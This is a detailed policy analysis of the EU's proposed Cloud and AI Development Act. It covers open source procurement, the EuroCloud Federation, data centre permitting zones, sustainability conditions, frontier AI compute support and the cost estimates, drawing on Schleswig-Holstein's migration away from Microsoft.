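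The state expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and a similar amount in later years, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. It planned to spend €9 million in 2026 on switching workplaces and improving the software. On these figures, the savings would cover that spending in about seven months. They come to around €500 a year for each of the 30,000 employees. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives the number of computers as 60,000, which would make the saving around €250 a year per computer.

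These figures come from the ministry responsible for the project and leave out what the state spent before 2026, what it now pays each year for hosting and support, and the cost of staff time. *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, a presentation by the state-funded innovation agency DigitalHub.SH, counts more than 16,000 working hours by change managers from January to August 2025, roughly the work of 15 full-time people. The project may well save money over several years, but the net saving is surely smaller than €15 million a year.

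The hardest technical problem is the specialist software officials use to handle tasks such as permits and benefits. Much of it was written to work with Microsoft Office. For example, when an official wants to answer a letter, the specialist program creates a template in the office software, according to the German computer magazine c't (2025). Some of these programs already have a connection to LibreOffice that only needs switching on, but for others the manufacturer has to develop one. In December 2025, about 20% of workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Word or Excel for reasons like this. Excel macros and Access databases also caused problems.

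The e-mail migration covered 41,500 mailboxes and led to about 2,000 reported incidents. DigitalHub.SH also lists organisational problems. Central IT management, local departments, Dataport and outside companies shared responsibility, and information often failed to reach employees.

Opposition politicians were harsher. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. In *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“*, Buchholz (2025) complained that the state was replacing Microsoft's note-taking program with one that the government knew lacked functions.

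By October 2026, 49% of state employees viewed the switch positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). The result is hard to judge without knowing how many of them liked Microsoft's software, but it suggests that the new programs are usable for a large part of the workforce and that the state still has many people to convince. LKZ's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern verabschiedet sich von Microsoft* (2026) reports that neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern is following, and that over 50,000 employees there should eventually work with open source programs.

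### An "open source first" rule

Zuzanna Warso and Irion want to turn Article 41 into an "open source first" rule, a phrase that can mean different things. CNLL wants an obligation to buy open source software, with documented, auditable reasons for every exception. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Linux company SUSE also demands a binding rule. Both would benefit, as SUSE sells open source software and CNLL represents companies that do.

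The main objection is the amount of work involved in migrating. In a parliamentary question printed in the German Bundestag's *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026), members of the party Die Linke said that 96% of German administrative staff use Microsoft products every day. If all their employers had to migrate within a few years, those employers would compete for the same specialists.

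Money for licences does not automatically provide the skills for a migration, either. According to Schrödter (2025), the requirements include staff to manage the introduction, manuals and videos, managers who lead by example, and cooperation from the makers of specialist software. Schleswig-Holstein could draw on a large public IT provider and still had not finished six years after its parliament's decision, so a small town would find it much harder.

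These are good arguments against forcing everyone to migrate, but a rule for new purchases and renewals would be much milder. An authority would compare open source and proprietary options and choose open source if it met the need at a reasonable total cost. Otherwise, it would publish its reasons. An office whose specialist software only worked with Excel would have an obvious reason to keep Excel. Small authorities could rely on a comparison by a central purchasing body. Recital 84 already mentions an "open-source assessment", so Parliament and the Council could start by adding that duty to Article 41.

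Officials might treat giving reasons as empty paperwork and copy the same excuse into every file. CNLL itself complains that existing national laws on open source have never been fully applied. Publishing the reasons would help, because open source suppliers would have a strong interest in reading them.

Even if Article 41 were binding, it would cover less than the Schleswig-Holstein programme. It applies to the "cloud and AI ecosystem or stack", which would include Nextcloud on a central server but probably not LibreOffice or Linux on an official's computer.

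The rule would also not guarantee European suppliers more business. Red Hat, one of the largest open source companies, belongs to IBM, an American company. Because the rule would not depend on a bidder's nationality, it would be easier to defend under world trade law, but any preference for European technology would have to come from the award criteria.

### The EuroCloud Federation

Articles 34 to 36 of the European Commission's proposal would set up the EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could share data centres and cloud services. If a national research agency had spare servers, for example, a ministry in another country could use them without a tender. It would work as follows:

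1. A public body or EU institution asks the Commission to let it join. Membership is voluntary.
2. A member that wants to share a service shows the Commission that it owns the hardware, provides the service itself and has suitable security measures.
3. If the Commission agrees, the member may offer the service to other members. The Commission runs a catalogue of available services and a technical platform for exchanging them.

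A member could also own the hardware and provide the service through a separate legal entity that it controls. Article 35 does not define control, but recital 71 gives three conditions for it. The member must have decisive influence over the entity's strategic objectives and significant decisions, the entity must have no direct private shareholders, and more than 80% of its activities must be tasks the member has entrusted to it. A city's own IT company would not qualify if it earned 30% of its income from private customers.

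The 80% test works poorly for jointly owned providers. Schleswig-Holstein probably could not share Dataport's servers as its own, because Dataport works for several states and no single state is likely to account for 80% of its activities. General procurement law has a separate rule for companies that several authorities control together, but recital 71 does not repeat it. Dataport might avoid the problem by joining as a public body in its own right, though letting its owners combine their shares of its work would be simpler.

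The limit on charges could be a bigger obstacle. A member may recover only the costs of sharing, which recital 73 describes as additional costs, such as isolating the other body's data and managing access. Suppose a region's data centre costs €10 million a year and a fifth of it is idle. If another authority used that fifth at an extra cost of €300,000, the region could charge that amount but not a €2 million share of the total. This works well for capacity that would otherwise go unused, but it gives no one a financial reason to build capacity for others. The federation would therefore probably stay small unless governments paid for that capacity from their own budgets.

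Members would also have to pay fees to cover the Commission's costs for the federation, and the proposal does not specify the amount. For a small authority, the fees might exceed the cost of the capacity it needed.

The limit on charges is meant to keep sharing outside procurement law. If public bodies sold capacity at a profit, they would act like ordinary cloud providers, and their customers would normally have to hold a tender. The Commission argues that sharing at cost is cooperation between public bodies, so no tender is required.

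Articles 34 to 36 do not require shared services to have a Union assurance level or to use open source software. A member could share a service that runs proprietary American software on the member's own servers. The member and everyone who used the service would then depend on the American supplier.

### Public bodies that rent their infrastructure

The answer to the researchers' question depends on whether the public body wants to use capacity or provide it, because the ownership condition in Article 35 applies only to the member that shares a service. A town that rents all its cloud capacity from Amazon could still join the federation and move some of its work to a ministry's servers.

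The town could not offer its rented Amazon capacity to others, and this restriction is deliberate. Otherwise, one ministry could sign a contract with a hyperscaler and pass the service on to hundreds of towns, none of which would have to hold a tender. The provider would gain a large advantage over its competitors, which recital 70 is meant to prevent.

Some arrangements fall between renting and owning:

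- **Rented space:** a public body that puts its own servers in a commercial data centre could probably share them, because CADA's definition of hardware covers electronic equipment that processes data, not the building around it.
- **Leased servers:** a body that leases its servers would fail a literal reading of Article 35, even if it would own them at the end of the lease.
- **Outside operators:** a body that owns the servers but pays a company to run them would meet the ownership condition, but the Commission might doubt that the body itself "provides the service".

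The text therefore answers the researchers' question, but the question points to a real weakness. The authorities that rely most on commercial clouds, and so most need an alternative, would have the least to contribute. The federation would depend on those that kept or rebuilt their own data centres. Schleswig-Holstein is better placed than most because, according to its *Open Source Strategie*, it already takes part in a shared cloud for German administrations.

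Authorities without their own servers could instead buy together. Under Articles 37 to 40, the Commission could run tenders for cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national authorities once at least two Member States had signed an agreement with it. An authority could join even if its own government had not signed. For a fee, small buyers would get more bargaining power and access to the Commission's procurement experts, but the provider would still own the servers.

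## Approving data centres and promoting AI

The EuroCloud Federation and joint purchasing would help public bodies use computing capacity that already exists. Through Titles II and III of CADA, the Commission wants to add capacity and spread the use of AI. The University of Amsterdam researchers doubt that new data centres would make Europe more autonomous. They also question whether the Commission has explained why data centres should get priority over other users of power, water and land.

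### How much capacity the EU has and wants

The industry measures data centre capacity in megawatts (MW) because the power supply limits how many servers a data centre can run and cool. In the impact assessment, the European Commission's staff expected the EU to have 12.4 gigawatts (12,400 MW) in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than customers wanted. The Commission aims to triple capacity in five to seven years, which would bring the total to about 37 gigawatts.

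Capacity would probably triple without CADA too, but later. The staff expect it to grow by 12% a year under existing policies, and at that rate tripling would take just under ten years. Tripling it in seven years requires growth of 17% a year, and in five years 25%. The most favourable of the staff's policy forecasts, about 60 gigawatts in 2036, implies average growth of roughly 15% a year. At that rate, tripling would take nearly eight years, so the target is ambitious even by that forecast.

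The staff set a tighter deadline of 2030 in the impact assessment, but CADA could do very little to help meet it. Parliament and the Council plan to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, and governments would then need time to designate zones for faster permits. The staff estimate that a data centre now takes 32 months from planning to operation, and that national fast-track measures could cut this by 14 months. The first data centres to benefit might therefore open around the end of 2029.

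Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65% of the EU's data centre capacity, mostly around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. Dublin attracted American companies with its low corporate tax and undersea cables, while Frankfurt has many banks as customers. The Commission wants to spread data centres more evenly, partly because distance slows connections. A signal takes about 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with less than 5 between western European hubs. The delay can matter for controlling machines or trading shares, but is hardly noticeable for uses such as filing a tax return.

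### Whether Europe is short of capacity

As evidence of a shortage, the staff cite a vacancy rate of only 7.4% in Europe's main data centre markets and a 51% rise in asking prices for small leases since 2022. Critics are not convinced, and the Open Markets Institute (OMI) reports that it emerged at a Commission workshop in June 2025 that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe had or how much more it needed.

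The Commission's figures give some support to this complaint. According to the impact assessment, Europe had about 1 MW of capacity per 100,000 people in 2022, and the EU had 2.75 MW per 100,000 in 2025. The two figures probably count different things. The 2025 total covers known commercial sites and leaves out those that companies run for themselves. If the figures were comparable, capacity would have almost tripled in three years, and the new target would look routine.

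The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 goes further, disputing that Europe lacks data centres at all in *Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control*, published shortly before the proposal. It suspects that dominant providers may create an appearance of scarcity by reserving capacity they do not need. It argues that the real gap is in software, where organisations depend so heavily on the hyperscalers' databases and identity systems that they cannot realistically leave.

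The vacancy rate cannot settle this dispute, because leased but unused space still counts as occupied. The staff themselves report that large cloud providers buy land and reserve power without building on the site. But a small provider faces higher rents whether the shortage is physical or artificial. To measure the real need, the Commission would have to know how much leased capacity customers use.

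Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor capacity, demand and the gap between them, but it would not require providers to publish how much of their capacity is in use. Both OMI and ARTICLE 19 want such a duty. It would be a small addition to a law that could direct public money into new data centres.

### A data centre's route through Articles 10 to 14

Under Article 10 of the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, every EU country where companies are adding data centre capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the Act's entry into force. Each government would choose the site after considering the electricity grid, network connections and several environmental factors. It could put the zone next to an existing cluster, even though the Commission wants to spread data centres out. A reluctant government could also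 designate only one small zone.

Before the company applied, the government would carry out the planning procedures and environmental assessments for the whole zone and then issue an "aggregated baseline permit" for data centres there. The company would need further permits only for what the baseline permit did not cover, such as features specific to its installation. If the company asked, a single information point would have to help it with every authorisation, from building permits to water use.

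The authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on the company's application once it was complete. Article 13 sets no consequence for missing this deadline. If national law has a special status for projects of the highest national significance, the data centre would receive it.

The Tilburg legal scholar Annelieke Mooij, in *The effectiveness of the Cloud and AI Development Act regarding data centres*, stresses that CADA is part of a broader EU strategy and should not be considered alone. This is true of its permit rules, because every data centre in a zone would benefit from the faster procedures in a separate regulation on environmental assessments, which is also still a proposal.

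Connecting to the electricity grid also depends mostly on other laws. Recital 41 excludes grid connection permits from the baseline permit, and the European Commission's staff report that a connection takes three to five years in Spain or Italy and seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The Spanish company could have its permits after one year and still wait several more for power. Article 10 would require grid planners to take the zones' needs into account where governments have analysed them, which might shorten the wait for later projects.

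The company could also apply to the Commission for the status of "data centre strategic project", whether or not its site was in a zone. The project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

- it directly supports essential public functions, such as healthcare or research;
- it has highly sustainable or innovative features;
- it helps to stabilise the electricity grid;
- it uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
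- it relieves a major shortage of computing capacity in its area and contributes significantly to the local economy.

It is unclear what the company would gain. Article 14 provides for the withdrawal of "all rights connected to that status" but does not list any. Funding is mentioned only in the recitals, where the Commission writes that strategic projects should receive support from EU programmes and that governments may subsidise them within the limits of state aid law. Public support should address a market failure and not replace private investment. How much a project received would therefore depend on later decisions about the EU budget and national subsidies.

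### What the sustainability conditions require

The researchers say that CADA does not adequately safeguard sustainability. The proposal contains quite a few environmental conditions, but most of them leave the outcome to national governments:

| Article | Condition | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | National strategies support data centres with a focus on those that meet high environmental and energy-efficiency standards | Governments must include such measures, but Article 7 does not define the standards |
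| 10(1) | Governments consider clean energy, reuse of waste heat, previously developed land and environmental impacts when choosing a zone | They must consider these factors, but may choose a site that performs badly on them |
| 10(2) | Governments analyse the zones' energy needs and effects on greenhouse gas emissions at least every three years | Only "where appropriate" to help develop the zones |
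| 11(1) | Governments use common EU indicators when they set sustainability requirements | Binding, but without minimum values or a clear duty to set any requirements |
| 13(3) | Governments carry out the relevant environmental assessments before issuing a baseline permit | Binding |
| 14(1) | Strategic projects can qualify through sustainable features or support for the grid | Optional, because a project can qualify on other criteria |

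Article 11 is the weakest point because its indicators would have every government measure the same things, such as energy and water consumption, without setting common limits. One government could demand very efficient cooling while its neighbour accepted almost anything. The indicators alone would therefore not prevent a race to the bottom between countries competing for data centres, which the Commission says it wants to avoid.

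The impact assessment describes a stricter scheme than the one in Articles 10 to 13. Under the option that left the zones to national governments, the European Commission's staff assumed that the EU would set sustainability requirements for access to the zones, and that only the most sustainable data centres would benefit. They estimated that operators would gain €8 billion to €27 billion over ten years, partly from lower energy use. The articles contain no such entry requirement, so the estimate does not match the proposal in that respect. They also omit the staff's objective that at least 80% of new installations should prioritise energy-efficient technologies.

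The EU previously had a clearer climate goal for data centres. In a 2025 consultation response, *Submission to the Public Consultation on the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Irion noted that the Commission had announced initiatives in 2020 to make data centres climate-neutral by 2030, but had not renewed this aim in its priorities for 2024 to 2029. CADA's recitals mention a target of 10,000 climate-neutral "edge nodes" (small computing sites close to users), but Title III has no equivalent for large data centres.

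EU law already requires larger data centres to report their energy performance, and those above 1 MW to reuse their waste heat where feasible. These rules would still apply in the zones. But if a site gets faster permits than other construction projects, it seems reasonable to ask for more than compliance with existing law. Some operators are considering gas turbines to avoid the wait for a grid connection, and Article 11 would not exclude gas-powered data centres from the zones. An EU-wide minimum rating for energy and water use would bring the proposal closer to the scheme that the staff assessed.

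### Who would own the new data centres

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, one of the researchers, warns that providers and developers from outside the EU "would retain a strong foothold" under CADA. None of the conditions in Articles 10 to 14 concerns the owner's nationality, so Amazon could build in an acceleration zone on the same terms as OVHcloud. An American company could also obtain strategic status. A Microsoft data centre, for example, would meet two of the five criteria if it served public hospitals and relieved a serious local shortage. The criterion closest to a European preference concerns European chips and servers, but it is optional and does not depend on who owns the data centre.

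American companies also seem likely to use most of the new capacity. The European Commission's staff write that non-European cloud providers are driving the current expansion. Amazon, for example, is investing €7.8 billion in its European Sovereign Cloud. The staff also expect Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of the demand for data centres in Europe by 2028.

A European landlord can own a data centre in which an American company controls all the servers and software. Many data centres belong to specialised landlords who rent out space, and the hyperscalers often lease this space before it opens. Landlords like such tenants because they fill a large site quickly. European cloud providers get what is left, on less attractive terms.

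If tripling capacity adds 25 gigawatts and the hyperscalers take 65% of that, they would get about 16 gigawatts, leaving about 9 for everyone else, including European cloud providers and companies that rent space for their own servers. European providers could grow a lot while the hyperscalers kept their lead, much as happened between 2017 and 2022.

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that European providers cannot sell services without servers, and they suffer more than the hyperscalers when space is scarce and expensive. The Commission also argues that the shortage forces European companies to run important work on foreign hyperscalers' infrastructure. More capacity might lower rents and give these companies more choice. Article 11 could also help, because governments would have to allocate resources in the zones on fair and non-discriminatory terms and prevent speculative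 reservations.

But non-discriminatory access would also protect the hyperscalers. A company with a signed customer for every megawatt is not speculating, even if it takes the whole zone. Capacity seems necessary for more autonomy but not sufficient, and the researchers' claim is correct in this form. Corinne Cath of ARTICLE 19 goes further, arguing that without firm protection of human rights, extra capacity would only strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Her claim is too strong if small European providers are short of space.

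The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) rejects the premise that Europe should try to do without American technology. In a brief written before the proposal, it argued that EU policy can make a real difference through faster permits, larger grids and more available power, and that sovereignty should not mean withdrawing from the only computing technology that can run the most advanced AI. On this view, an American data centre in Spain would benefit Europe by bringing computing power closer to European users and giving them more capacity for AI. It would not protect them from an American order to suspend the service, the risk that Title IV addresses. Much of the disagreement is about whether autonomy means having enough computing power or controlling it.

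The technology industry group CCIA Europe (2025) put streamlined permits and better zoning rules at the top of its 12 recommendations for CADA. The association dislikes Title IV, but Title III includes much of what it asked for.

Excluding foreign owners from the zones would be hard to reconcile with the EU's trade commitments and would slow construction, since these companies are making much of the investment. In the impact assessment, the staff considered two milder options: reserving some zones for data centres of particular value to the EU, for example because of the users they would serve, and attracting smaller customers to the zones. Articles 10 to 14 include neither. Another option would be to require every owner to offer part of each large site to smaller providers at market rates, which would directly address the problem of advance leases.

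### Competition for power, water and land

According to the European Commission's staff, data centres accounted for 22% of Ireland's electricity demand in 2025. The staff call this "up 5% from 2015", but they almost certainly mean up from 5%, the share Ireland's statistics office recorded for that year. The grid operator feared overloads and in effect stopped new data centre applications in Dublin, which reportedly stalled €8 billion to €10 billion of planned investment. Irish interest groups also complain that housing projects wait longer for electricity.

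Municipalities in the Dutch province of Noord-Holland have imposed several moratoria on new data centres, most recently in Amsterdam in 2023. The region's long waits for grid connections also affect factories that want to replace gas with electricity, because they need capacity on the same network.

Ireland is an extreme case, so its experience does not show that data centres would overload the grid everywhere. The staff expect data centres to use more than 200 terawatt-hours a year across the EU by the early 2030s, roughly 8% of the EU's current electricity consumption. But they warn that without better planning, the expansion could crowd out the electrification of other sectors and increase public opposition.

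Water is a more local problem. A data centre with evaporative cooling can use up to 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would use about 7 million litres a day, as much as the households in a town of more than 50,000 people. Other cooling methods need less water but often more electricity. The staff do not consider water a general obstacle in Europe, though it could well be one in parts of Spain or Italy.

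The researchers question whether the Commission explains convincingly why data centres should have priority over other needs. CADA would give them priority for permits and land, through the 12-month limit and the highest national status where one exists. Articles 10 to 13 do not move data centres ahead of homes or factories in the queue for electricity, but data centres would benefit indirectly because grid operators would take the zones into account when planning new lines. CADA also contains no general priority for water.

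The European Commission justifies the special treatment in recitals 37 and 41 on the grounds that data centres can bring investment and jobs, make Europe more resilient and support cleaner energy systems, for example by helping to run smarter grids. These are good reasons to build some data centres, but they apply equally to one that runs a grid control system and one that generates advertising videos. The researchers' objection is sound here, because the recitals do not compare these benefits with those of other projects and so do not explain why a particular data centre should get a permit before a hospital or a housing estate.

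The Commission could reply that the zones would reduce these conflicts. If governments choose sites with spare grid capacity, disused industrial land and a district heating network that can use the waste heat, data centres would compete less with other users than they do around Dublin. A data centre with large batteries can also support the grid at busy times. This would be better than letting each developer look for a site, but it depends on governments choosing well, and Article 10 only requires them to consider these factors.

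The industry is more enthusiastic. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA, 2026) calls CADA "an important step towards addressing Europe's growing need for compute capacity". Digitalisation World's *EUDCA backs new cloud and AI development act* adds that the need for power, workers and faster permits has to be balanced against local needs and sustainability. In the Commission's consultation, 97% of data centre operators supported faster approval for strategic projects, but only 30 answered, and they would all benefit from it.

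Governments already have to consider the power supply when they designate a zone. The procedure would be better if they also published who else is waiting for a connection there, how much water the area can spare, and why they prefer a data centre to the alternatives. This would not require a fixed ranking of users, and Ireland and Spain might reasonably reach different conclusions.

### Local participation

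CADA's rules on data centres give residents a limited role. Article 10 requires a government designating a zone to involve national, regional and local authorities, as well as telecoms and grid operators, but does not mention residents or environmental groups. Article 12 lets the information point coordinate information for the public "with the aim of increasing public acceptance", an aim that treats local opposition mainly as an obstacle to construction.

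People would still have some say, because EU rules on environmental assessment generally require public consultation and Article 13 keeps the relevant assessments. But much of the assessment would take place when the government approved the zone, perhaps years before anyone knew which company would build there, how large the site would be or how it would be cooled. Once the baseline permit was in force, residents might have fewer opportunities to object to the actual project.

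An early assessment can consider the combined effect of five data centres, which separate assessments might miss. But residents can only comment usefully if they know roughly what to expect. A second, shorter consultation on each large project would preserve most of the time saved. Skipping it could delay or stop projects. ARTICLE 19 reports that local resistance has slowed or stopped data centres in some places, and the European Commission's staff list community opposition and appeals among the causes of long permit procedures.

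### The Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives

Title II covers what Europe would develop and run in its data centres. Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's proposal set eight objectives for the "Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives", a framework for research and deployment programmes:

| Objective | Examples of what the programmes would support |
|---|---|
| Efficient data centres | New cooling systems, reuse of waste heat, energy storage |
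| European cloud technology | Open cloud systems for strategic sectors, AI servers with European chips |
| Frontier AI | Models at or near the current state of the art |
| Physical AI | Robots, drones and autonomous vehicles |
| Industrial AI | Specialised models and shared training data for companies |
| AI agents | Secure platforms on which many agents can work, and methods for testing them |
| AI in the public sector | Shared models and training data, tools for administrations and healthcare |
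| Wider adoption | Advice centres, training, use of European cloud providers |

The Commission and governments would pursue these objectives through large joint projects called "grand challenges". CADA gives them no budget. EU research and digital programmes "may" contribute, and so may governments and private investors. Commission staff used a fictitious amount in their calculations to avoid anticipating the negotiations on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The grand challenges could become a major industrial policy or do little more than rename existing projects.

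Title II focuses more on European suppliers than Title III does. One of its objectives is to increase the use of European cloud providers, and every country would have to set up "Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI" that put organisations in touch with them. But Article 2 does not define a European provider, so a hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary could claim to be one, and a centre that wanted to exclude it would have to create its own test. The ownership rules in Annex II could supply a definition.

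Articles 3 to 6 set no general rule on which companies could receive money. Eligibility would depend on the funding programmes, some of which may restrict foreign-controlled companies. This keeps CADA flexible, but the law itself would not guarantee that its industrial policy benefits European-owned firms.

### Computing time for frontier AI

Articles 8 and 9 offer more specific support to "frontier AI priority projects". Frontier AI means general models, or systems built on them, that "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art, so a project could qualify without aiming to overtake the leading American companies. The Commission would select projects through open calls, and each would have to meet three conditions:

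1. It is a pioneering project to develop and scale up frontier AI.
2. A European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal body that several Member States set up together) or another entity eligible for EU funding runs it, and at least three Member States take part.
3. The participating countries pool computing time and other resources.

In return, the EU would at least match the AI computing time that the countries contribute, as far as its own share of Europe's public supercomputers allows. If three countries together gave a project 5 million processor hours, the EU would add at least another 5 million. If the EU had only 2 million to spare, it would add 2 million.

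A company could not qualify on its own, however good its model. The French developer Mistral, for example, would need a project backed by three governments. This requirement spreads the cost and makes it less likely that one country's favourite company receives all the support. It may also slow projects down, because three governments have to agree on a plan and models can become outdated within months.

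The limit on available capacity matters even more, because public supercomputers also serve scientists and the European Commission wants to protect projects that already have computing time. Articles 8 and 9 would let Europe concentrate more of its existing public capacity on a few models, without creating any new machines. That could help a project get started but would hardly match what the large American companies spend.

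Priority projects would not have to publish their models or run them on European-owned clouds. A consortium could train a model on public supercomputers and then offer it through Amazon or Microsoft. Requiring an open licence would let any provider run the model, so the public computing time would contribute to autonomy for longer. It would also make participation less attractive to companies that sell access to their models.

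### Effects on rights and jobs

The University of Amsterdam researchers argue that CADA focuses too heavily on growth and the potential benefits of AI, and pays too little attention to fundamental rights, employment, local communities and the environment. Article 7 lists eight things that every national cloud and AI strategy must contain. They include faster adoption of AI, investment in computing and better access to data, but not an assessment of jobs lost or of risks to people affected by automated decisions.

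The strategies must also follow the "AI first" principle, which urges organisations to consider how AI could help whenever they review their work. Under recital 32, they should also take the potential risks into account. A municipality could therefore decide against using AI for welfare decisions, but the law would push it to look for uses first.

The Commission's discussion of fundamental rights in the explanatory memorandum supports the researchers' criticism. Its three paragraphs cover personal data and the benefits of European cloud services, but not what might happen to workers, patients or benefit claimants if public bodies used much more AI, even though such an increase is one of CADA's objectives.

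Title II contains some safeguards. The programmes would support privacy-enhancing technology for health data and better tests for AI agents, and the new centres would offer retraining. The Commission can also point out that the AI Act already regulates the risks AI systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that data protection law applies too. CADA does not need to repeat these rules.

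The AI Act addresses the objection about rights better than the one about jobs. It regulates how a risky system may be used, for example in recruitment, but does not set out how a government should help call centre staff whose work a ministry has automated. Retraining helps some of them, but a strategy to speed up adoption should at least include an estimate of how many people will need it.

Consultation is similarly one-sided. In recital 30, the European Commission refers to existing alliances of businesses, government representatives and other experts for advice on the programmes, but not to trade unions or civil society groups. Article 7 does not require governments to consult the public on their strategies either. Parliament and the Council could add effects on employment and rights to the list in Article 7 and require a public consultation on each draft strategy. Governments would have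 to assess their strategies at least every three years, and could use those reviews to check whether AI had improved public services and what had happened to the people who used to provide them.

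## Estimating whether European providers would gain ground

The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the European cloud market by 2035, from about 15% to 30%, a level they last held in 2017. CADA would close only about 1.4% of the market to most foreign-controlled providers, and European companies probably serve part of that already. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from customers who could still choose Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

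### The path to 30%

The 30% is a target, although it is easy to mistake for a forecast. In an annex to the impact assessment, the European Commission's staff ask what it would take to reach it. They divide the market into three groups of customers, assume that European providers start with 15% of each, and let that share grow at a different rate in each group:

| Customers | Part of the market | Yearly growth of the European share | European share in 2035 | Contribution to the total increase |
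|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 60% | 3.5% | 21.2% | 3.7 points |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 26% | 7% | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
| Public sector | 14% | 15% | 55.6% | 5.7 points |
| **All customers** | 100% | | 28.2% | 13.2 points |

The staff give a reason for each rate. Large companies often need the same service around the world, so most would keep an international provider and perhaps add a European one. Many small companies do not use the cloud yet and care about price. Public bodies would buy jointly and need sovereign services. These reasons make it plausible that the European share would grow, but they do not support any particular rate. The staff warn that they "picked" the rates "to broadly match the desired outcome".

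The total is still below 30%. The public sector row also contains an error. The staff's figures correspond to growth of 14% a year, but at 15% the share would reach 60.7% in 2035. Correcting this would bring the total to just under 29%.

The path still shows what would have to happen. More than half of the increase would have to come from private customers, whom CADA would not require to buy anything. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the Commission should evaluate the law five years after its adoption. If Parliament and the Council adopt it at the end of 2027, the Commission could check progress against the path at the end of 2032, when the European share should be about 23%.

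The staff also estimate what would happen without CADA. In their three scenarios, European providers have 10%, 15% or 17% of the market in 2036. Agence Europe contrasts the 30% target with the "optimistic" 17%, which could give the impression that the Commission expects its own law to fail. But the 17% is the best case without the law, so CADA would have to add about 13 points even in favourable conditions. (The revenue figures beside these scenarios seem to contain a factor-of-ten error. If €564 billion is 15% of the market over twelve years, foreign providers would earn about €3,200 billion, not the €31,956 billion in the table.)

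The Commission is inconsistent about its goal. In the main text of the impact assessment, it wants to reduce reliance on "non-European" services, but in the executive summary, on "non-sovereign" ones. An American provider that obtained level 2 would help with the second goal but not the first.

### Expected costs and savings

For the compulsory cloud measures, the European Commission's staff estimate the following costs and savings over ten years:

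| Group | Costs | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | €4–18 billion | €21–61 billion |
| Cloud providers | €0.2–0.5 billion | €2–5.1 billion |
| Private companies in highly critical sectors | €0.5–2.6 billion | – |
| The Commission | €0.5–0.8 billion | – |

Agence Europe reports costs of €820 million to €4.4 billion alongside the savings of €21–61 billion. The costs are for a voluntary scheme that the Commission did not choose, while the savings are for the compulsory one. Comparing them makes CADA look much cheaper than Commission staff expect it to be.

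A significant part of the public savings would come from joint purchasing. The staff assume it would handle 2% of national authorities' cloud and AI purchases at first and 20% after ten years, with prices falling by 10% at first and 20–40% at the end. On their figures, public bodies would spend about €45 billion on cloud services in 2030. If joint purchasing already handled a fifth of that and saved 40%, it would save €3.6 billion a year. It therefore seems that savings could reach the upper estimate of €61 billion only if spending grew very fast or if open source software and shared capacity saved a large additional amount.

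All of these savings are also uncertain because joint purchasing, the EuroCloud Federation and open source would be optional, while the risk assessments, which cause most of the costs, would be compulsory.

Providers would save money because one audit would be valid throughout the EU. The staff estimate the savings at €8–25 million per service, assuming a provider sells in 5 to 15 countries. Hyperscalers sell that widely, but many European providers depend on their home market. IONOS earned 56% of its 2024 revenue in Germany, and almost 90% of the customers of Aruba, a leading Italian provider, are in Italy. American companies that obtained level 2 could therefore receive a good part of these savings.

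The staff also describe wider benefits, such as greater resilience and more income staying in Europe, but don't estimate their total value. They cite a McKinsey estimate that Europe could gain up to €480 billion a year by 2030 if it adopted AI widely and European providers captured most of the value. With equally wide adoption but foreign providers, the gain would be about €375 billion. On these figures, over three quarters of the benefit would come from using AI, regardless of who supplied it.

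### What it costs to move

Most of the public authorities' costs would come from moving applications from one cloud to another, which the European Commission's staff call "porting". An authority has to plan the move, set up the new environment, adapt the application, transfer the data and test everything. It usually pays for both clouds for a while. The staff estimate that porting takes 50 working days and €20,000–50,000 for a small application, 400 days and €200,000 for a medium one, and 1,000 days and €500,000 for a large one.

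Much depends on how closely an application is tied to its old provider. One organisation moved a document database with 1.5 billion records and replaced proprietary components with open source ones. This took about 8,000 hours, the work of four or five people for a year. The organisation should find its next move easier, because it can reuse some of the code and experience.

For a medium-sized municipality with 200 IT systems, the staff estimate a cost of €4.7–6 million over five years. They assume that the municipality moves all 60 of its cloud systems, although 70% of them need only level 1. If its current provider obtained level 1, as the hyperscalers easily could, the municipality could leave those systems in place and pay far less.

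The European Commission's staff estimate that moving every cloud application that needs level 2, 3 or 4 would cost €86.3 billion across all 6,400 public bodies in their calculation. They call this figure "maximalist" and use €3–15 billion instead, because they expect moves only at levels 3 and 4.

This lower figure leaves out level 2, which accounts for two thirds of the applications in the €86.3 billion estimate. The omission is reasonable if American providers can obtain level 2 and keep their customers. If auditors decided that a company under American control could never prevent access by US authorities, many public bodies would have to move, and the cost could approach the higher figure. That would exceed even the most optimistic estimate of the savings. The staff cannot assume both low migration costs and a large shift to European providers at level 2.

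The staff also write that no measure would oblige an authority to move an existing service, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-month deadline in Article 29. The deadline would probably raise costs, because authorities could not wait for their contracts to end and would compete for the same specialists.

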